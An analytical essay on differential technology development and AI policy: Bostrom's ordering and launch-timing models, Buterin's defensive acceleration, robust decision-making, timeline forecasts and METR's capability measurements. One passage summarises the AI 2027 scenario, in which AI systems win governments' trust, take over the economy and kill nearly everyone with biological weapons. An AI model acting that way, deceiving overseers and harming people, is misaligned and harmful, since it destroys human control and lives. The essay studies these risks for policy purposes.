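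In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with the concept and set out to make it usable outside the small community that had discussed it. They include technologies that replace a dangerous one as well as those that defend against it or make it safer. For example, solar power protects the climate by replacing coal. It is also good evidence that governments can steer technology. Germany and later China subsidised solar panels heavily, and the price of panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. Solar was an easier case than Bostrom's, though, because scientists had measured the danger before governments spent the money.

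### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and a protective technology would reduce this to 0.2 percent. If protection arrives ten years after the danger, the chance of catastrophe during those ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3 percent. If a government brings protection forward by five years, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.998⁵, or about 10.5 percent.

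| What the government changes | Years without protection | Chance of catastrophe within ten years of the danger's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 18.3% |
| Protection comes 5 years sooner | 5 | 10.5% |
| The danger comes 5 years later | 5 | 10.5% |
| Both come 5 years later | 10 | 18.3% |
| Protection comes 5 years sooner, the danger 3 years sooner | 8 | 15.3% |

The risk in the table depends on the gap between the arrival of the dangerous technology and that of the protective one. Delaying both technologies by five years postpones the dangerous decade but makes it no safer. Slowing all research to half its speed would be worse if the gap then grew to twenty years, because the chance of catastrophe before protection arrived would rise to about 33 percent.

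The example also shows the flaw in the excuse about rivals. Suppose a laboratory withdraws from the dangerous project, a competitor finishes it one year later, and work on protection continues as before. The gap shrinks from ten years to nine, and the ten-year risk falls from 18.3 to 16.8 percent. The laboratory's withdrawal removes about a twelfth of the risk, even though the technology still arrives.

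These sums are based on the assumption that the danger builds up for as long as people are exposed to it. Bostrom calls this a state risk in *Superintelligence*. He contrasts it with a step risk, which people run once, when they make a transition. Switching on a machine that might escape control is closer to a step risk. The danger then depends on how well people have prepared by that day, so a delay helps only if they use it to prepare.

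### The order for AI

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom restates the conjecture and the principle and applies them to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He thinks it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before other very dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to protect people from superintelligence, and might hasten its arrival by providing better computers.

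Suppose that each technology carries a 10 percent risk, but that a safe superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9 percent. But if developing superintelligence first leaves people so little time to prepare that its risk doubles to 20 percent, the total becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.99 = 20.8 percent, and it is safer for nanotechnology to come first. The benefit of having superintelligence first is therefore not automatically a reason to hurry its development. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, remarked that Bostrom's question of whether faster or slower progress improves the odds is complicated.

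Brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular human brain into a computer, makes the order even harder to choose. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the next part of the chapter, lists reasons to want emulations before other AI. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so AI's later arrival would be less explosive. They might also be better than ordinary people at controlling AI, because they would be closer to it in ability. But humanity would then face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and later to AI. The guide concludes that emulation probably makes the transition to machine intelligence less risky, but that the benefit is unclear once the risk of a second transition is included.

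Funding emulation might also fail to produce emulations first. Researchers who partly understood how the brain works might use that knowledge to build an AI that resembles a brain in some ways but not in its values. Bostrom calls two technologies coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other. A funder who ignores the coupling may bring about the more dangerous technology while trying to develop the safer one.

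### Choosing what to speed up

One objection to steering technology is that nobody can tell which technologies protect. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defence, even though it sounds protective. Each feared that a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first, and that the other side would respond to any defences by building more missiles.

But some cases are much clearer than this. Better ventilation removes germs from indoor air whether they come from a laboratory or a sneeze, and it does not help anyone make a weapon. A government could do a lot of good by funding only clear cases like this one. It would still need to know roughly what kind of threat to expect, and it can know this only to a limited extent because later inventions are hard to predict.

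A harder problem is that the same research often advances both safety and the technology that creates the risk. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. The researchers wanted AI to do what people intend. The method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that practical work of this sort speeds up AI development by making AI more attractive to customers and investors.

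Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has defended the research partly by arguing that it brought advanced AI forward only a little. That may be true, but it depends on what other developers would have done without him, which nobody can check. In the worked example, research that brings protection forward by five years and the danger forward by three is still worth doing, though it reduces the risk much less than it first seems to. If it brings both forward by five years, its only effect is that the danger starts earlier.

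### Rivals and rulers

Competitors may refuse to slow down, or may only pretend to. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom cites strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and maintaining the taboo on such weapons as an example of differential technological development. A treaty and a taboo qualify only because he counts institutions as technology. The example is also awkward because the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

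This objection applies mainly to slowing dangerous technologies. Preventing one requires the cooperation of everyone who could build it, but a single country can develop a vaccine and give it to the rest. In the worked example, slowing the danger and speeding up protection reduce the risk equally, so a government that distrusts its rivals should prefer to speed up protection. Slowing can still work without universal agreement when a few countries do most of the research, since the others would need years to catch up.

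The people who do the steering may also be dangerous. To slow a technology, somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous and make others obey. An established company could use the rules to keep out competitors, and a government could forbid a weapon to everyone but itself. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom considers inventions that would let a single person kill millions with ordinary materials, and concludes that a civilisation able to cope with them would need constant worldwide surveillance, in some cases before anyone made the invention. Yet *The Future of Humanity* counts a global tyranny as an existential disaster if it is horrible enough and nobody could ever overthrow it. By Bostrom's own standard, the surveillance would reduce one existential risk and increase another. He can reply that a mistaken government is easier to recover from than extinction, but this is much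 less clear if the government can watch everyone who might oppose it.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in 2023 and developed it in an essay of January 2025. Like Bostrom, he wants protective technologies to come sooner, but he wants them to work without a central authority that decides who is good and who is bad. His examples include air filters, vaccines, software that is provably free of certain flaws, and tools that help readers judge what they see online.

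This answers the worry about power well for germs and hackers but is less convincing for superintelligence, as Buterin partly recognises. In the 2025 essay he supports making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. In case that is not enough, he also suggests an arrangement that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to build large AI chips that stop working unless international bodies approve them every week. Very few people would have to control such a system, which is what he had hoped to avoid.

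*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, challenges the whole approach. In one of its endings, AI systems win the trust of governments, take over much of the economy and then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In July 2025, Buterin replied that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while keeping everyone else's defences roughly the same. He argued that if AI could design such weapons by 2030, people would also have used AI to build far better medicine, air filtering and computer security.

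He is right that a forecaster should not assume that only the attacker improves. But in the scenario, people get advice and protection from the same AI systems that later attack them, and better air filters are little help if the attacker designed and runs them. Defensive acceleration would have to include defences that do not depend on the most capable AI. Weaker systems might be able to build adequate ones if the strongest system is not too far ahead, but they would have the least time if its abilities jumped suddenly.

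## How the reasoning applies to AI policy

It is hard to show that the 2007 essay influenced AI policy. The clearest link is through Bostrom's own work, from the essay to *The Future of Humanity* and then to *Superintelligence*. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) does not cite the essay, although it also concerns a technology that nobody fully controls. Other work on AI policy draws on decision research and forecasting, and its frequent resemblance to Bostrom's reasoning doesn't show that anyone took the idea from him.

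### Directions instead of a fixed policy

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter that dates from 2018, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for advice that people with very different political aims could accept. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives this century, and ask how this should change a person's policies, whatever those policies are now.

The "vector field" approach takes its name from the diagrams in which physicists draw an arrow at every point of a space. In this approach, each point is a political position, and the arrow gives the direction in which someone who holds that position should move. Someone who gives an aim the emphasis X today should give it the emphasis f(X) in the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. Suppose one minister would spend 5 percent of an AI budget on safety and another would spend 20 percent.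 If f adds ten percentage points, they should move to 15 and 30 percent. Both can then vote for the same increase, even though they still disagree about the right amount.

Bostrom and colleagues think some arrows, or directions of policy change, are nearly the same for every ideology. The method would be useless if each ideology needed its own. Superintelligence might kill everyone, so almost everyone has more reason than usual to want developers to be careful. A race between developers could make them careless, so almost everyone also has more reason to want countries to be able to cooperate. The chapter excludes advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want both to attack.

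However, some of the chapter's aims compete. It recommends that progress come soon enough to benefit people now alive, but also that developers accept delays for safety. People will weigh these aims differently depending on their values, as the chapter acknowledges about the benefits of speed. The method is therefore least helpful to a government deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down. It also starts from people's current positions, so it doesn't settle whose values to use if superintelligence changes what people want.

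### Policies for several futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making, a way to compare policies without agreeing on probabilities, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to simulate how each candidate policy would do in a very large number of futures. They look for the futures in which a policy does badly, revise the policy and test it again. They want a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely future. One measure they use is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there.

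Suppose a government can accelerate AI development, pause it, or proceed in stages with safety checks between them. AI could turn out to be easy to control (future A) or hard to control (future B).

| Policy | Yield in A | Yield in B | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | −8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Pause | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Staged development | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

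Staged development has a largest regret of only 3, so a government that wants to limit its regret should choose it, even though it is not the best policy in either future.

Suppose someone points out another possible future, C, in which a less careful rival overtakes any country that slows down. In C, accelerating yields 3, pausing yields −12 and staged development yields −10.

| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
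|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Pause | 8 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Staged development | 3 | 2 | 13 | 13 |

Accelerating has the smallest maximum regret once the omitted future is included, although nobody has learned anything new about A or B. Including that future reverses the advice, so it is a crucial consideration in Bostrom's sense, and even a very careful analysis of the first table would not have revealed it.

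The reversal is narrow. If staged development yielded −8 in future C instead of −10, its largest regret would be 11 and it would rank first again. The rule also ignores how likely each future is. If A and B are equally likely, staged development has the lowest average regret as long as the chance of C is below about 21 percent. Someone who wants to race because of a rival should therefore show that the rival is fairly likely to win, not only that it might.

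An analyst using Lempert's method would also look for a better policy, such as developing AI in stages but preparing to speed up if a rival came close. If this policy yields 6 in future A, 1 in B and 0 in C, its regrets are 4, 3 and 3, so its largest regret is far below those of the other policies. But the government would have to recognise in time that it was in future C.

Another approach is to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, describe a guide that advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, keep harm from spreading and preserve the ability to adapt. They note that people may know AI can help with some cyberattacks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. A hospital with good offline backups is better off whatever the increase. This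 approach is sensible for harms from which a society can recover, but measures such as backups can't protect against extinction.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom is much more definite about speed in his 2026 paper because he narrows the problem to the interests of people now alive. He calls this a person-affecting perspective. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die.

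In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97 percent. The limit is this high mainly because the model assumes such a large gain in life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

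The launch can also wait while researchers make it safer, though people keep dying in the meantime. Let p be the risk of launching today, and suppose safety work removes a share g of the remaining risk each year. The best delay in years is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r = −ln(1 − g). If t comes out negative, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

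| Risk of launching today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In the middle column, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of safety work would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss are equal. In the left column, safety work is so slow that waiting isn't worthwhile even when the launch has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

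Bostrom then adds that caring less about distant years usually favors a later launch, while a better quality of life afterwards favors an earlier one. The complication that most affects his advice is that safety work may progress unevenly. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, becomes available, because they can then examine the real system and use it in their work. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, followed by a slowdown. His recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

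Hurrying towards AGI, as this advice recommends, could make the recommended pause harder to carry out. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he also says that current leads are only a few months. If everyone hurries, nobody may have a long enough lead to pause. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he lists many ways this could go wrong. For example, work might move to secret military projects, or the pause might become a permanent ban.

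Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, along with what he calls "arcane" matters such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. Leaving out future generations matters most, because he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be best if their interests count and the delay makes extinction less likely. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

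Critics objected that the premise nearly guarantees the conclusion. If all that matters is how long and how well present people live, and only superintelligence can let them live for centuries, almost any gamble on it looks good. They added that people now alive do care whether humanity survives after they die, so the premise misdescribes even their concerns. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complex view whose parts philosophers can usefully work out separately. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving all possible future people equal weight.

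This is a good defence of writing the paper, but the critics are right that much depends on the premise. If each living person regarded the end of humanity as a loss equal to one additional life of 1,400 years, the limit in the simple model would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent. If the loss were equal to ten such lives, the limit would be about 9 percent. Very few governments are indifferent to extinction, so they should not read the delays in the table as advice.

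### Planning for many arrival dates

Anyone who wants to move fast and then pause also has to guess how close AGI is. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord (2026) argues that nobody should plan around a single date. Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, forecasts the arrival of AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. In March 2026 his median date was 2038, and his 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. Lazar's technological horizon would cover only the early part of that range.

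Even people known for early forecasts are very uncertain. Ord points to Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and forecast when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would arrive by then, and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

A minister who hears that experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive may choose the date that suits her. Ord compares this to a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt because experts also find it credible that it won't. He doesn't think the minister can wait for the uncertainty to clear up either, since it probably won't until it is too late for most responses. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, because they would be least ready for it.

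Toby Ord thinks specialists who already concentrate on early arrival should also keep some long projects going. A book needs about five years to have much influence, but if there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Some good ideas also take a long time to find. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from August 2026, he describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their numbers of nuclear bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them.

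In the EA Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader replied that work aimed at an early arrival of AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. This seems right for technical safeguards but less so for political work, because a plan that depends on the current American president and the current leading companies may be useless by 2035.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives another reason to prepare early. It argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while institutions went on making decisions at about their present speed. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Some of the new problems would arise before superintelligent advisers existed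 to help solve them, and by then a small group might have seized power permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend starting on those problems now. Officials can do this without a precise forecast. For instance, rules about who may control a country's most powerful AI are probably easier to agree on while nobody knows who will have it.

### The evidence dilemma

Preparing too early also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a United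 Nations panel gave a similar warning in July 2026. The evidence dilemma is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the regulation, as well as the technology, may become hard to change.

The demand for evidence can be an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that opponents of regulation used it this way for tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. It recommends that regulators start with rules that help people identify and study the risks, and it proposes fifteen goals for such rules. Starting there fits the earlier calculation, in which an inquiry was worthwhile even if the policy was not. A government can also drop a reporting requirement more easily than it can undo the release of a dangerous model.

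Developers and governments can also decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that frameworks for doing this might reduce the dilemma. Bostrom's 2026 paper supports the idea. When safety tests are available, the best plan in his model is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. But his imagined tests are crude. A system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent chance passes eight times in ten, so a few passes hardly distinguish the two.

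Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy with rules that call for stricter safeguards before a danger is proven. In May 2025 it applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution explains the difference. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold.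 Cotra thought it already had.

She was relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the assessment that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, which is exactly the threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the rule should already apply.

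### Faster progress, harder measurement

METR measures a model's capabilities by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. According to Newsroom America, METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

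The measurements became less precise as the models improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discussed METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it often guessed how long a person would need for them. With a doubling time of four months, models would take about 15 months to go from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had applied to models above 24 hours, nobody could have been confident whether it covered Opus 4.6.

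Longer tasks make these estimates better, but some abilities are hard to score at any length. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with company data on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. This discrepancy matters a lot for a rule about automated research, which requires good judgment about what to study, but less for a rule about hacking, since an attacker can easily check whether an attack worked.

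A developer also needs time to install safeguards. Suppose this takes six months. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 during installation, so the developer would have to start when the horizon was about 21 hours to have the safeguards ready for models that can do 60-hour tasks. To be fairly sure of not being late, it would have to use the upper end of the estimate, which was already 66 hours for Opus 4.6. It would then often install safeguards before it needed them, which may be acceptable if it can easily remove them.
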